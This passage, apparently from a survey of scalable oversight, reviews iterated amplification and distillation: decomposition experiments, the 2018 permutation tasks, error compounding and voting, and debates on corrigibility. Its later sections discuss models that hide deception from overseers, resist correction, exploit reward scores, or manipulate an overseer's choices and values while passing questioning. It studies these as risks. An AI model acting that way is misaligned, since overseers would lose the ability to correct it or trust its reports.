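Delegation also lowered the panels' accuracy on questions that Gemini alone got wrong, from 36.2% to 21.8%, which the average does not show. This happened partly because people relied too much on the AI, but the subtasks also steered them. In one case, raters had to choose the better of two replies to a user who worried that streaming had changed the art of writing. All three unassisted raters correctly chose reply A. The assisted raters saw subquestions with Gemini's answers already filled in, such as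 which reply validated the user's concern with more empathy and detail. The subquestions and answers favoured reply B, and all three assisted raters chose it. The breakdown repeated a preference the model already had, although it looked like careful deliberation.

Splitting a question can also lead raters to a wrong answer when the model is right. One factual question asked for a Danish film director born a given number of years after two other Danes. Gemini's answer was correct, but the raters saw only its subquestions. Each rater started from a different fact that Gemini had filled in, and they ended up with three different directors, all wrong. One rater's breakdown had included the right name in the first round, but arguments in the second round ruled it out.

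### Splitting up the instructions

*Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (Zhou, Xi and colleagues, February 2026) splits up the job of saying what one wants, whereas the studies so far split up the job of answering a question. Its example is a person who asks an AI for a recipe-sharing website but cannot list everything the site needs.

An AI agent turns the request into a tree of topics, such as core functions, business rules and design. At the end of each branch, it asks the user to pick or rank a few options, and the user can also reply that they don't care or don't know. The agent summarises the choices and adds them to a running record. It then revises the rest of the tree before moving on, because the parts are linked and an early choice can change which questions come later. Finally, a model writes a requirements document from the record.

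Zhou and colleagues tested the method on 37 websites. For each one, they wrote detailed requirements and gave them to a second AI that played the user. The score was the share of those requirements that the finished document met.

| Model writing the document | No interaction | Free conversation | Tree of choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.481 | 0.503 | 0.670 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.597 | 0.565 | 0.618 |
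| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.464 | 0.359 | 0.554 |

The headline improvement of 54% is Gemini's gain over free conversation, which made Gemini perform worse than no conversation at all. Compared with no conversation, the gain is 19% for Gemini and less than 4% for Claude. Part of the gain remained when users answered the simple questions without the tree, so some of the benefit comes from asking people to choose instead of describe. Scores also rose as users answered more questions, so a comparison must use the same number of questions to isolate the effect of the tree.

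One hired non-expert tried the system on ten cases, and the scores again rose with more interaction. The simulated user's requirements were fixed before the conversation started, but a real person may form a wish only on seeing the options, which gives the agent that writes them some influence over the goal. This is an issue for a fixed-goal design. Zhou and colleagues also warn that early misunderstandings could build up and steadily lead the system towards the wrong objective.

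### Judging a task that does not split

A difficult medical diagnosis may require knowledge from several specialties, so no single doctor can confirm it. But a cardiologist can often rule out heart disease. In *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision*, Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) use such partial judgments from different specialists to measure an AI's accuracy without splitting the case into parts.

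Suppose each question has K possible answers, each in a different specialist's field. The tester picks a specialist at random for each question and asks whether the correct answer is the one in that specialist's field. A yes identifies the correct answer, while a no rules out one wrong answer. Each wrong answer is equally likely to be ruled out because the specialist was chosen at random.

Let A be the AI's true accuracy and q the share of questions on which the AI avoids the answer that the specialist ruled out. When the AI is right, it always avoids that answer. When it is wrong, it has chosen one of K − 1 wrong answers, and it avoids the ruled-out one with probability (K − 2)/(K − 1). So

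q = A + (1 − A)(K − 2)/(K − 1),

which rearranges to

A = (K − 1)q − (K − 2).

With four options, an AI that avoids the ruled-out answer 90% of the time has an estimated accuracy of 3 × 0.9 − 2, or 70%.

A rejection carries less information than a correct answer, so the tester needs n × (1 + (K − 2)/A) rejections to match the precision of n correct answers. That is about four times as many in the example above, and 71 times as many with 16 options and an AI that is right 20% of the time.

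Yin and colleagues found that the estimates behave as the formula predicts. On a set of medical abstracts, a model's estimated accuracy was 70.4% using ordinary labels and 68.8% using rejections alone. On Japanese financial reports from 16 industries, the estimates were 19.4% and 10.8%, and the second was very unstable. They also used the rejections to guide an automatic search for better AI workflows, and the workflows it found outperformed those designed by hand.

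However, no specialists took part. The researchers generated the rejections from the known answers, so every simulated expert was reliable and no two fields overlapped. A real cardiologist will sometimes wrongly rule out heart disease. The method also needs a list of options with one correct answer, so it doesn't apply to much of the transit decision. For example, no specialist's expertise can rule out the view that outlying districts deserve a better service.

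### Wentworth's objection and the replies

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, doubts that decomposition works as broadly as iterated amplification needs it to. He accepts that some problems can be divided well, as when production lines divide up manufacturing and competitive markets divide up the supply of interchangeable products. But a method that relies on decomposition has to split hard problems, then split the subproblems, and so on, and a single subproblem that people cannot split could spoil the whole result. He is more hopeful about decomposing problems in mathematics than problems that involve the real world.

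His evidence comes largely from human organisations, which often gain little from adding people. Critics reply that copies of one person or model would not have the conflicting interests that cause much of this inefficiency. Economic theories of why firms exist and why bargaining fails mostly assume such conflicts.

Wentworth answers that coordination is difficult even among people who share a goal, because they lack information about each other's work. He has seen this in start-ups of about 20 people who generally weren't competing for credit. Another participant in the discussion describes a shared house during the pandemic, where the residents trusted one another but spent hours each week negotiating rules about infection risk. They saved most of that time by charging a dollar for each one-in-a-million chance of catching Covid that a resident took on. From the price, residents could tell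 how much a risk would affect the others, which they had been unable to work out by discussion.

He also expects large trees to select for persuasive messages. A copy deep in the tree might ignore its question and reply that the person at the top urgently needs to know something else. If the message is compelling enough, each copy passes it up, whether or not it is true. This can happen without any copy being dishonest, and a larger tree produces more messages that could be passed up this way. One proposed remedy is to let the copies run experiments on many of the subquestions, so they can test claims empirically.

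Other critics think he overstates the evidence from organisations. Companies achieve things that no individual could, often because different people work on different parts, even if each additional employee may add less than the one before. A defender of Ought's approach adds that Ought deliberately made its experiments difficult. If short-term workers who had not read a textbook could solve its hardest exercise, that would be strong evidence for decomposition. Their failure would be weak evidence against it, because small trees of impatient people may fail at tasks that large trees of AI models would complete.

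The 2026 experiments are more useful here than examples of organisations, which are unlikely to settle the question, because they show which tasks fail and how. They support Wentworth on problems whose parts constrain one another, and his critics on chains of separate lookups. Wentworth's claim that one bad subproblem can ruin everything also depends on the overseer not noticing it. An overseer who knew that a subproblem did not split could have a copy answer it whole or consult a specialist. In the stolen-money case, the overseer could not have learned from the model's 14 confident answers that this was needed.

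## Training a model on the combined answers and repeating the loop

When splitting a question does produce a better answer, that answer takes a lot of work, because an overseer and several copies of the assistant model, X, have to produce it together. Distillation, the other half of the loop, trains X to give the same answer in one step.

### Four processes at once

Christiano and colleagues run both halves of this loop continuously, as four parallel processes:

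1. H answers questions with help from X, and the system records each question, every subquestion and subanswer, and H's final answer.
2. A second model, H′, learns from these records to predict H's decisions, meaning which subquestion H asks next and which answer H gives at the end.
3. H′ takes H's place and works with X on many more questions. The system stores each question with the resulting answer.
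4. X learns to predict those answers from the questions alone.

H′ saves human time, because X needs far more examples than a person could work through. Christiano and colleagues expected H′ to need much less data than X, since it has the easier job of choosing subquestions and combining subanswers. H′ still has to keep learning throughout the run, because X returns mostly nonsense early in training. An H′ that had seen only early records might ignore X's answers just as they became useful.

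X first learns to answer the questions that H can answer without help. H can then use X's answers to handle slightly harder questions, X learns those too, and the process repeats. At each point the combined system does a little better than X alone, and Christiano and colleagues describe X as chasing this moving target. But because the target depends on X, it can also get worse when X does. To stabilize training, they used a running average of X over about 1,000 batches of examples as the helper, instead of its latest version.

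The finished X answers questions without splitting them. Christiano and colleagues use decomposition only to produce training data, and expect X to find its own method, which may handle a problem as a whole. This makes X faster and helps with problems that are inefficient to solve in pieces. It also removes a safeguard, because someone who trusted the joint answers because each step was small enough to check can't check X's answers the same way.

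### The thirteenth power of a permutation

The permutation problem from the 2018 paper is simple enough to work by hand. The smallest version has eight items, and a rule σ that sends each item to a new position:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After one application of σ | 5 | 8 | 7 | 6 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 3 |

Suppose the question is where item 1 ends up after 13 applications, written σ¹³(1). For odd powers, H uses the rule

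σ²ᵏ⁺¹(x) = σ(σᵏ(σᵏ(x))).

Here k is 6, so H needs two answers from X and one direct lookup:

- Where does 1 end up after six applications? X answers 4.
- Where does 4 end up after six applications? X answers 3.
- Where does 3 go in one application? The table gives 7.

H answers 7, and the pair "σ¹³(1), 7" goes into X's training data. Following the table one step at a time gives the same result: 5, 2, 8, 3, 7, 4, 6, 1, 5, 2, 8, 3, 7.

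X can supply the sixth power because it has already learned it from answers that H built from two third powers. H can work out a third power alone, with three lookups. X therefore learns the third power first, then the sixth, then the thirteenth. The power roughly doubles each time, so five levels are enough to reach the 63rd, the highest in the experiments.

Suppose X gets the first subquestion wrong and answers 8. Six applications to 8 give 5, and one more gives 2. H therefore answers 2, and X learns a wrong answer. H can't notice the error unless two answers contradict each other.

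### What game-playing systems have that amplification lacks

The loop closely resembles the training of AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing program from the AI company DeepMind. In *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification* (2017), Christiano explains that the program learns to predict from a board position which move it will eventually choose and who will win. To choose a move, it uses these predictions to guide 1,600 steps of search through possible continuations. It then learns to predict the result of the search directly. Better predictions make the next search stronger, so the search results it learns to predict also improve. Expert iteration, a method other researchers developed in the same year, has the same structure.

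In Go, the rules determine who won even if both players move at random, and this result keeps AlphaGo Zero's predictions tied to reality. Iterated amplification has no such outside objective. When a commenter raised this point, Christiano agreed that AlphaGo Zero is "better-grounded" and more likely to be stable, and said this was part of the motivation for the 2018 experiments.

Both loops settle when X can already predict the larger system's answers. In Go, if long searches cannot improve a player, the player is probably strong, because the search results depend partly on who wins. In amplification, the same condition shows only that H working with X gives the same answers as X alone. Whether those answers are true depends on H's method and on whether errors stayed small along the way.

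AlexMennen (2018), in *A comment on the IDA-AlphaGoZero metaphor*, adds that people often don't distinguish alignment from capability in a Go program, and measure its success on a single scale. A Go program that plays better is also doing more of what its designers want. But an AI that gives better-informed transit advice might still weigh the city's interests wrongly. AlphaGo Zero's success is therefore evidence that the loop can build ability, but not that it preserves what the overseer wants.

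### Five problems and a coded overseer

The 2018 experiments tested whether the loop could learn at all without outside answers. Christiano and colleagues compared it with ordinary supervised learning, which did get the correct answers, on five problems:

| Problem | Question for X | How H splits it | Calls to H |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation powering | Where does an item end up after many applications of a rule? | Ask twice about half as many applications, and look up one more if needed | 7,000 |
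| Expression evaluation | What is the value of a variable defined by other variables? | Ask for the values of those variables, then look up the result | 6,000 |
| Union find | Which label belongs to the group containing this point? | Ask for a point on the way to the label, then ask about that point | 20,000 |
| Shortest path | How far is it from one point in a network to another? | Ask for the first step, then for the distance from there | 24,000 |
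| Wildcard search | What do all the values that match a pattern add up to? | Fill the first blank with 0 and then with 1, and add the two sums | 10,000 |

The loop learned all five tasks, with at worst a modest slowdown. Supervised learning needed tens of millions of labelled examples, while the loop needed only 6,000 to 24,000 calls to H. X also trained on a great many examples in the loop, but H′ produced them, so the two numbers count different things. Reducing the calls to H matters because in a real application they would take up a person's time. The loop needed so few because the procedure for splitting a problem is much simpler than the skill of solving it.

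The computation needed for each question roughly doubled. To produce one training answer, the system called X and H′ three to ten times each. X then trained on that answer about ten times, so producing it took about as long as learning from it.

Christiano and colleagues raised the size of the problems from 8 to 64 items in stages, moving on whenever X predicted at least 85% of the answers in its own training data. This test didn't require knowing the true answers. It excluded cases where H had returned a question mark because the subanswers were inconsistent, since X could easily learn to predict those without mastering the problem.

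The shortest-path problem is the least tidy and so perhaps the most like real work. To find the first step of a route, H asks X for that step, then gets an alternative by asking again or picking a random neighbouring point. H keeps whichever looks closer to the destination. The subquestion is no simpler than the original, but X still improves because H can compare suggestions and sometimes finds a better one by chance.

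The program that stood in for H always split a problem correctly, without human fatigue or inconsistency, which made it unusually easy for H′ to imitate. Christiano and colleagues say the experiments don't show whether people can decompose interesting real tasks, or whether a model could learn people's messier decompositions.

All five problems also have correct answers that a program can compute, so the researchers could measure success, but H never had to make a value judgement. The researchers could also use a ready-made set of training questions that covered every subquestion, whereas a developer working on transit advice would have to build one. The experiments therefore provide good evidence about whether the training is stable and how much computation it takes, but almost none about human oversight.

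### Copying answers or learning a score

In these experiments, X learned to imitate the combined system by predicting its answers. Christiano and colleagues suspected that many important applications would instead involve learning a reward function from the combined system, as in learning from human feedback, and training X to score highly on it.

*Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, Ajeya Cotra's summary of the method, places ways of training a model on a spectrum from narrow to broad. In narrow training, the model imitates an expert or receives frequent scores for how reasonable each of its choices is. In broad training, it receives an occasional score for how things turned out and may find its own way to raise that score. Broad training can discover strategies that no person would think of, including ones that exploit flaws in the score. Narrow training reduces that risk by keeping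 the model close to known human behaviour, but also limits what it can do. Cotra presents the loop as a way to avoid this trade-off, because it can use narrow training in each round and still build up abilities far beyond those of any one person.

Hubinger (2020) notes in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* that when the model is trained by imitation, the limit of the process is HCH, the imagined unlimited tree of people, though only with unlimited data, training time and model size. A commenter on Cotra's summary makes a similar argument for finite training. If the person has two copies of the model to help in each round, and the model starts out knowing nothing, then after n rounds the model is in effect imitating a group of 2ⁿ − 1 people. The commenter thinks this version is safe because imitation is safe, but that the version trained with a reward is not.

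Hubinger is less confident about imitation because a model that gives the right answers in training might be pursuing some other aim and behave differently later. He proposes that the overseer, helped by the current model, inspect that model for deception or other catastrophic behaviour each time the training target changes. This overseer is at least as strong as the system the model learned to imitate. But the model could become stronger than that system by finding a more compact way to reach the same answers, and a deceptive model might be better at hiding its deception than the overseer is at detecting it.

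Imitation also preserves rare mistakes. If the combined system gives a disastrous answer 1% of the time, a perfect imitator does too. Training on a reward can average such mistakes out. Suppose the overseer should score the disastrous answer 0 but mistakenly scores it 1 in 1% of cases. The answer's average score is then 0.01, and a model trained to score highly will still avoid it.

The danger with rewards is consistent mistakes, because training favors outputs that the scorer overrates. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026) describes one response, in which researchers train a model against a learned reward, pause to collect written feedback from experts, use it to update the reward model, and then resume training. The reward model is built from the model in training, so the two are similarly capable. The updates correct the reward as the model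 learns to exploit it, but only if the experts can still recognize the faults. On work beyond human scale, repeated training can produce faults that they no longer recognize.

Scoring each choice separately does not fully avoid the problem either. Another commenter on Cotra's summary asks whether a model that is rewarded for reasonable choices would create situations where some choice looks especially reasonable, like a villain who stages a threat in order to be seen defeating it. One reply suggests rewarding the improvement in the situation, V(s₁) − V(s₀), where V is a person's judgement of how good a state of affairs is. Over several steps, however, these rewards add up to

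[V(s₁) − V(s₀)] + [V(s₂) − V(s₁)] + … + [V(sₙ) − V(sₙ₋₁)] = V(sₙ) − V(s₀).

The model would again be maximizing how good the final situation looks, the broad objective that step-by-step scoring was supposed to avoid. The proposed answer was to keep the time horizon short, so that the model gains little from elaborate plans.

Some experimental evidence also favours imitation. Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, gave language models a trait, such as sycophancy or superstitious optimism, and then repeatedly trained models on their predecessors' outputs. When each new model started from the original and imitated the previous model's answers, the trait usually stayed level or faded. It grew only with particular amounts of data. In one case, it increased when 24 examples were used to establish it but almost vanished with 26. In a variant that used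 free-form documents instead of answers, the trait grew markedly in 12 of 270 trials.

The trait grew reliably when training instead taught a model to prefer its predecessor's answers to the original model's, and each round continued from the last. It mostly stopped growing when the researchers restarted from the original model in each round. These experiments had no overseer or decomposition, so they test only the distillation half of the loop. They suggest that developers should restart from a clean model when they can, particularly if they train on preferences. The 2018 system did not restart X, which kept learning from one continuous stream of answers.

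Safer distillation may also be slower. A commenter on Christiano's AlphaGo Zero post considered a company building a highly capable AI using only supervised learning it could trust to be safe. The commenter gave a 30% chance that this would take at most ten times as long as building one without that restriction, but was guessing and knew of no strong evidence either way.

### How small errors add up

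Whichever form of training a developer chooses, X will imitate imperfectly, and later answers will depend on its mistakes. Suppose each answer needs two correct subanswers, and each round adds a new error with probability e, because H combines the subanswers wrongly or X learns the result badly. Let f_d be the chance that an answer is wrong after d rounds. An answer can fail because either subanswer was wrong or because of the new error, so

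f_d ≤ 2f_{d−1} + e.

Starting from f₀ = 0, this gives

f_d ≤ (2ᵈ − 1)e.

With e = 0.1% and d = 6, the chance of failure is at most 63 × 0.1%, or 6.3%. After ten rounds the formula gives 102%, so it no longer limits the chance of failure. The formula is pessimistic because it assumes that H never catches a wrong subanswer. Christiano and colleagues saw errors compound mildly on permutations, where the combined system was slightly less accurate at each level than X was at the level below, because it needed several correct answers from X at once.

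Voting can slow this growth. If three copies answer independently and each is wrong with probability e, the majority is wrong with probability

3e²(1 − e) + e³.

For e = 5% this is 0.7%, and for e = 0.1% it is 0.0003%. If the overseer could apply such a vote to every error in the six-round example, the bound would fall from 6.3% to about 0.02%.

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, show how far voting can go under good conditions. Their task was the Towers of Hanoi puzzle, in which a player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution has 2²⁰ − 1 moves, or just over a million. The system asked a language model for one move at a time and took new samples until one answer was k votes ahead of every other. If the model is right with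 probability p and there is only one competing answer, the correct one wins with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ).

Without voting, a model that is right 99% of the time would probably fail within a few hundred moves. If an answer had to lead by three votes to be accepted, the model would make about one error per million moves and still fail the whole puzzle about two-thirds of the time. Requiring a lead of four votes would cut the chance of failure to about 1%. The real system completed the million moves without an error, using a relatively small model.

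Voting suits the puzzle well because the steps were known in advance and each had one correct answer that a program could match exactly between samples. Two good transit recommendations may differ in wording, emphasis or even conclusion, so counting identical answers would not find a majority. The copies could discuss their proposals and vote on which are acceptable, but then the result depends on how well they judge each other's work.

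Voting also requires errors to be independent. In *universality and security amplification*, Christiano imagines that one day in a million he feels an irresistible urge to watch the world burn. A large group of his copies could handle this by voting, because two of them are very unlikely to have the urge on the same day. But if a particular argument caused the urge, every copy that read it would be affected, and voting would not correct the error.

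Meyerson and colleagues try to reduce shared errors by discarding any answer with warning signs, such as bad formatting, on the theory that a model that gets the format wrong has probably reasoned badly too. This doesn't catch wrong answers that look normal, and language models share many of those. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that pairs of models often choose the same wrong answer, and that more accurate models do so more often. Two models with no publicly stated connection gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, even though at least one model was right on 98.4%.

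Those were different models, and copies of one model have even more in common. Suppose X is wrong 5% of the time, and in four-fifths of those cases every copy makes the same mistake. A vote of three then reduces the error only to about 4%. Distillation can make this worse, because it trains the model on the shared mistake, and the next round's copies will give it more consistently. A different kind of check, such as searching the original documents or using a second model with different training, helps an overseer more than adding copies of X.

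### Language models trained with the loop since 2025

Deep Cogito, an AI company in San Francisco, has made the most prominent use of the method's name. Its *Cogito v1 Preview* (2025) announced five openly available models with 3 to 70 billion parameters, the numbers set during training. The company says it trained them by iterated distillation and amplification, starting from existing Llama and Qwen models. The amplification step uses more computation to reach a better answer, for instance by writing out the reasoning, checking answers or sampling several. The distillation step trains the model to reach that answer directly. The company also says that a small team developed the models in about 75 days, and that the models outperformed the best open models of the same size on most standard benchmarks.

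The next release extended the approach to models with up to 671 billion parameters. Deep Cogito's *Cogito v2 Preview* (2025) compares the process to AlphaGo, with the model's reasoning taking the place of the search through moves. The largest model matched a recent version of DeepSeek R1, a leading open reasoning model, while reasoning 60% more briefly. Successful distillation should have this effect, since a model that has absorbed the results of long reasoning has less left to work out. The company spent less than $3.5 million in total on the eight models it had trained by then.

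The announcements don't mention a person who splits questions among copies of the model and combines their answers. Deep Cogito calls the method an alignment strategy and says it is not limited by an overseer's intelligence. In Christiano and colleagues' method, however, the overseer's judgement is the only source of the goal. Deep Cogito says it uses its method on all kinds of tasks, including those with no checkable answer, but does not explain what determines which answer is better for those tasks. Its second announcement lists reliable supervision of AI systems much smarter than humans as something developers still need.

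Later publications do not fill the gap. Deep Cogito's *Introducing Cogito v2.1* (2025) reports scores in mathematics, science, coding and factual knowledge, and says that the training supervised the reasoning as well as the final answers. None of these scores measures whether the model keeps to an overseer's goal. Outsiders cannot easily investigate this. The European Open Source AI Index found that the model's weights are available, but it found no training code, data from the later stages of training or peer-reviewed paper.

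Other developers use the words even more loosely. *SAGE-32B* (2026) describes a "Distillation and Amplification" pipeline in which a model learns to use software tools from five million examples produced by a larger model from DeepSeek. The training data also includes three plausible wrong commands for each correct one, such as booking a flight for a past date. Because the examples come from a stronger outside model, copies of the model being trained play no part in producing them.

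The method for distilling critiques in *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to the original loop. It pairs a strong model with a weaker one that comments on its answers. The weaker model doesn't have to know the solution, as long as it can point out something useful, such as a missing condition. The strong model revises its answer using the comment. Training then teaches the strong model to answer without the comment the way it would have answered with it, and the cycle repeats with new answers and comments.

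The strong model's average score on a test of following instructions rose from 61.6% to 68.7%. Its average score on 121 difficult science questions rose from 38.2% to 42.7% after six rounds of training but fell back to 39.3% after ten. Most of the gain in science therefore depends on stopping at the right round, and identifying that round requires the correct answers.

It is also unclear how much the comments themselves contributed. Before any training, the researchers tested how comments affected a fixed model's answers, counting a question as solved if any of sixteen attempts succeeded. On the instruction-following test, the share of questions solved rose from 77.8% without comments to 90.8% with them. But it reached 88.0% even when the researchers reused bad comments, choosing ones that had turned a correct answer into a wrong one where possible. They did not test revision without a comment,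 so the model may have benefited largely from getting a second try.

The training also depends on known answers. Jin and colleagues keep a comment only if it is relevant and the revised answer is correct, so someone has to know the correct answer. An overseer of work that nobody can check would not know it. Without this filter, misleading comments would enter the training data, which can do harm. In the experiment with the fixed model, the model did slightly worse on science questions with bad comments than with no comments.

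The 2018 experiments used no known answers during training, but they covered only toy problems and relied on a flawless coded overseer. The newer work uses realistic tasks, but it either relies on known answers or a stronger teacher, or takes its standard of quality from an undisclosed source. A direct test of oversight would use realistic tasks without known answers during training. Real people would split up questions that they cannot answer alone, a model would train only on their joint answers, and the researchers would withhold the correct answers until the end. They could then compare this model with one trained on the same people's unaided answers to see whether the loop had extended human judgement or had only made the model more capable.

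## Keeping the goal the same from round to round

A more capable model is useful to the overseer, H, only if it still serves H's goal. When that goal is meant to stay fixed, the method relies on an inductive step that if Xₙ, the assistant model after n rounds of amplification and distillation, serves H's goal, then Xₙ₊₁ does too. If this holds, people could check the first model while it is weak and trust the later ones that they cannot check.

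The claim can fail at either step. During amplification, H and the copies of Xₙ might together produce answers that don't reflect what H wants, even if each copy does its part well. During distillation, Xₙ₊₁ might learn to reproduce good answers while acquiring some other aim.

Small chances of failure add up over many rounds, as mistakes do in a tree of helpers. A goal with a 99.9% chance of surviving each round has only a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 rounds. Smaller steps make it easier for one model to check the next, but they also mean more rounds. The method therefore needs a way to correct errors in the goal after they occur.

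### Why a rough copy of the goal might be enough

Christiano thinks corrigibility can keep the goal the same from round to round. In *Corrigibility* (2017), he describes AI systems that help him find out whether he built the right AI, correct its mistakes, stay informed about what it does, clarify his own preferences and remain in control. Other writers often use the word more narrowly, to mean that an AI lets people switch it off.

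He expects this behaviour from a model that learns to do what the overseer wants in the short term. Such a model shuts down when the overseer presses the off button because the overseer wants it to. Even a crude picture of a person is enough to predict that they dislike being deceived, so the model doesn't need an accurate picture of human values.

A model that pursues its own estimate of the overseer's long-term values is more fragile. If the estimate is slightly wrong, any correction counts as a loss by the model's own standard, so the model has a reason to resist it. A roughly corrigible model has a reason to accept correction, because it can predict that H would want its picture of H's preferences to improve, however imperfect that picture is. When it helps to build a successor, it will therefore aim at what H actually prefers rather than at its own approximation.

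Christiano calls this a "broad basin of attraction", meaning that many starting points lead to acceptable outcomes. He compares the process to walking along the bottom of a ravine, where a small misstep does little harm, rather than along a balance beam.

A simple model shows what the argument needs. Let gₙ be the error in the goal after n rounds. Suppose each round adds new error d and corrects a share c of the existing error, so that

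gₙ₊₁ = (1 − c)gₙ + d.

With d = 1 and no correction, the error reaches 20 after 20 rounds. If each round corrects 25% of the error, it never exceeds d/c, or 4. If each round corrects only 5%, the error approaches 20. If the system stops being corrigible when the error reaches 10, it stays corrigible with 25% correction but stops being corrigible in the 14th round with 5%. The outcome depends on how strong the correction is compared with the drift, and nobody has measured either.

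Christiano calls his picture a simplification and grants that corrigibility learned from examples cannot protect against failures of the learning itself, such as a model behaving wildly in an unfamiliar situation. In *Prize for probable problems* (2018), he offered $10,000 for the best evidence that his approach was doomed. He listed possible obstacles himself, including that corrigibility might be incoherent, hard to learn, or lost during amplification.

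### New tasks and new powers

Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, argues in *Problems with Amplification/Distillation* (2018) that "preserving alignment" from one round to the next is not well defined. An AI is aligned if it acts in people's interests, but he says this usually holds only for certain tasks and levels of power. For example, a spam filter serves its user well as long as it cannot influence which messages people send.

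Let Tₙ be the tasks that Xₙ attempts and Pₙ the set of policies it can choose from. Armstrong accepts that some process could ensure that Xₙ₊₁ is still aligned on the old tasks Tₙ with the old options Pₙ. But the loop is meant to produce models that do more, so Xₙ₊₁ has to be aligned on the new tasks Tₙ₊₁ with the new options Pₙ₊₁. A commenter on a later post gives the example of an AI that is indifferent to how much energy it uses. It starts at one watt and uses ten times as much after each round. Its indifference causes no trouble in the early rounds, but after ten rounds it uses 10 gigawatts.

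Splitting up the work adds to the problem because a helper may lack the context to tell whether an action is acceptable. For example, whether a driver on the way to an important meeting may run over a pigeon depends on whether it is a common city bird or the last of its species. Sending every helper the full context would defeat the purpose of decomposition. Specifying every trade-off in advance would require the complete statement of human values that the method is supposed to make unnecessary.

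Armstrong also worries about the helpers who summarize information and predict outcomes for H. On a decision far beyond H's ability, they can push H towards almost any conclusion by their choice of words, without stating anything false. A bias that all the copies share is enough to cause this, even if they don't conspire. Human preferences are also partly undefined and contradictory, so every summary may influence how H settles them. For example, a transit official who has never considered what a quiet street is worth has no settled goal to preserve on that question, and may form a view from the first summary that mentions noise.

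Manipulation can develop without anyone intending it. Suppose H asks several copies of X for a plan, giving each a different random starting point, and stops as soon as one plan looks good. Distillation then trains the next model to produce plans that H accepts quickly. Suppose also that 5% of plans win H over by manipulation, and that H is twice as likely to choose any given manipulative plan as any given honest one. If each new model reproduces the mixture of plans that H chose, the share of manipulative plans rises to about 10% after one round and 46% after four. Looking for manipulation may not help, because H would then be selecting plans in which it is well hidden.

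The overseer can also be the one who manipulates. Someone who supervises an early round might distrust later overseers and have the helpers write answers designed to push those overseers in the right direction. Armstrong notes that a person might do this for good reasons.

In a later exchange, Christiano defined an aligned model as one that takes no unaligned actions and judges its successor in a way that preserves this property. Armstrong agreed that a property defined this way would carry over between rounds, but doubted that people could give it to the first model. He expects most usable definitions to fail to carry over, to be too narrow to serve as a good goal, or to already contain everything people value, in which case the rounds would be unnecessary. To avoid this problem, one commenter proposed an AI that is uncertain about what people want and keeps asking them. It could go through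 many useful rounds before it had a full account of human values.

### The billionaire's valet

Wei Dai, a computer scientist who writes about AI safety, replied that Armstrong had left out corrigibility. In Christiano's scheme, the copies of X are supposed to be corrigible rather than to hold and act on H's values. H has to work in the same way, so a religious fanatic in that role would ruin the scheme. Dai thought that models might learn corrigibility more easily than values, and keep it despite larger errors, but warned that this advantage might not be real.

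In *The limits of corrigibility*, Armstrong (2018) answered with the example of a valet. An ageing billionaire wants to look through family photo albums before deciding how to divide his money among his grandnephews. He won't have time to see them all, so the valet can influence the will by putting one grandnephew's best photos on top. A representative selection would clearly be better. But suppose the billionaire says he cares only about kindness, and the valet knows he also values flattery and would admit it if gently coaxed. It is unclear whether a corrigible valet would coax him. If the billionaire instead asks for help choosing a charity, and has only vague ideas about what makes one good, whatever the valet emphasizes will shape what he ends up wanting.

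An AI can learn to avoid lies, threats and emotional abuse, but Armstrong thinks this achieves little if the AI can still convince anyone of anything in an hour of pleasant conversation. He concludes that an AI can be corrigible about important long-term decisions only if it first works out what the person truly values, and that corrigibility adds little once it has done so. He thinks weaker forms of corrigibility could still be useful on the way to a better solution.

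Christiano replied that people can ask the AI what it is trying to achieve. If it says it wants to change the user's beliefs, the user can object, and a corrigible AI will stop. If it gives a misleading answer, further questions will probably expose an inconsistency unless it tells an elaborate set of lies. He hopes such questioning would separate corrigible systems from deceptive ones, with no borderline cases. Armstrong objected that a manipulative valet could truthfully say it was trying to help the billionaire write his will to the best of his abilities.

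Dai then described an AI that would pass Christiano's test. It honestly offers to lay out the arguments for and against some value, but it overrates certain kinds of argument and presents them very clearly. The user asks many questions, gets honest answers and adopts the wrong value. The "basin" has then moved, because the AI now serves a user who holds the new value, and nothing pulls it back towards the user's original view.

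Christiano agreed that the AI should serve the current user. Other people, events and the AI itself may influence that user's values, but he thought the AI should do so only in ways the user wants, so that the user is no worse off than after ordinary reflection. He pointed out that schooling, new kinds of work and declining religiosity have also changed people's values without their approval. He accepted that protecting people from honest moral mistakes is a separate problem, but considered it less urgent.

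Given this concession, the method may keep H in control of how the goal changes, but it does not guarantee that H will have the same goal after many rounds as before the first. Dai's concern that small errors could compound into a large change therefore still applies.

### What an overseer loses by seeing small pieces

Dai's own main objection is about the low-bandwidth overseer, who for security reasons sees only small inputs from a fixed set. Dai (2018), in *Can corrigibility be learned safely?*, compares this overseer to a translator who receives only fragments of text. Translators have much knowledge that they couldn't write down as rules and can use only when they read whole sentences in context.

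The same may be true of corrigibility. Dai explains that to help a user without taking over, a person builds a picture of the user from all the available information and uses it to interpret the request. They then look for an action that balances the request against the user's values and keeps the user in control. People cannot fully explain how they do this. An overseer who sees only fragments would take requests too literally and might not notice that they were ambiguous.

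An AI could try to learn these skills later from books and recordings or by questioning other people. But this brings back the original dilemma, because long exchanges might corrupt the people it learns from, while short ones would leave out much of what they know. Christiano awarded $5,000 of his prize money to Dai's post and the surrounding discussion.

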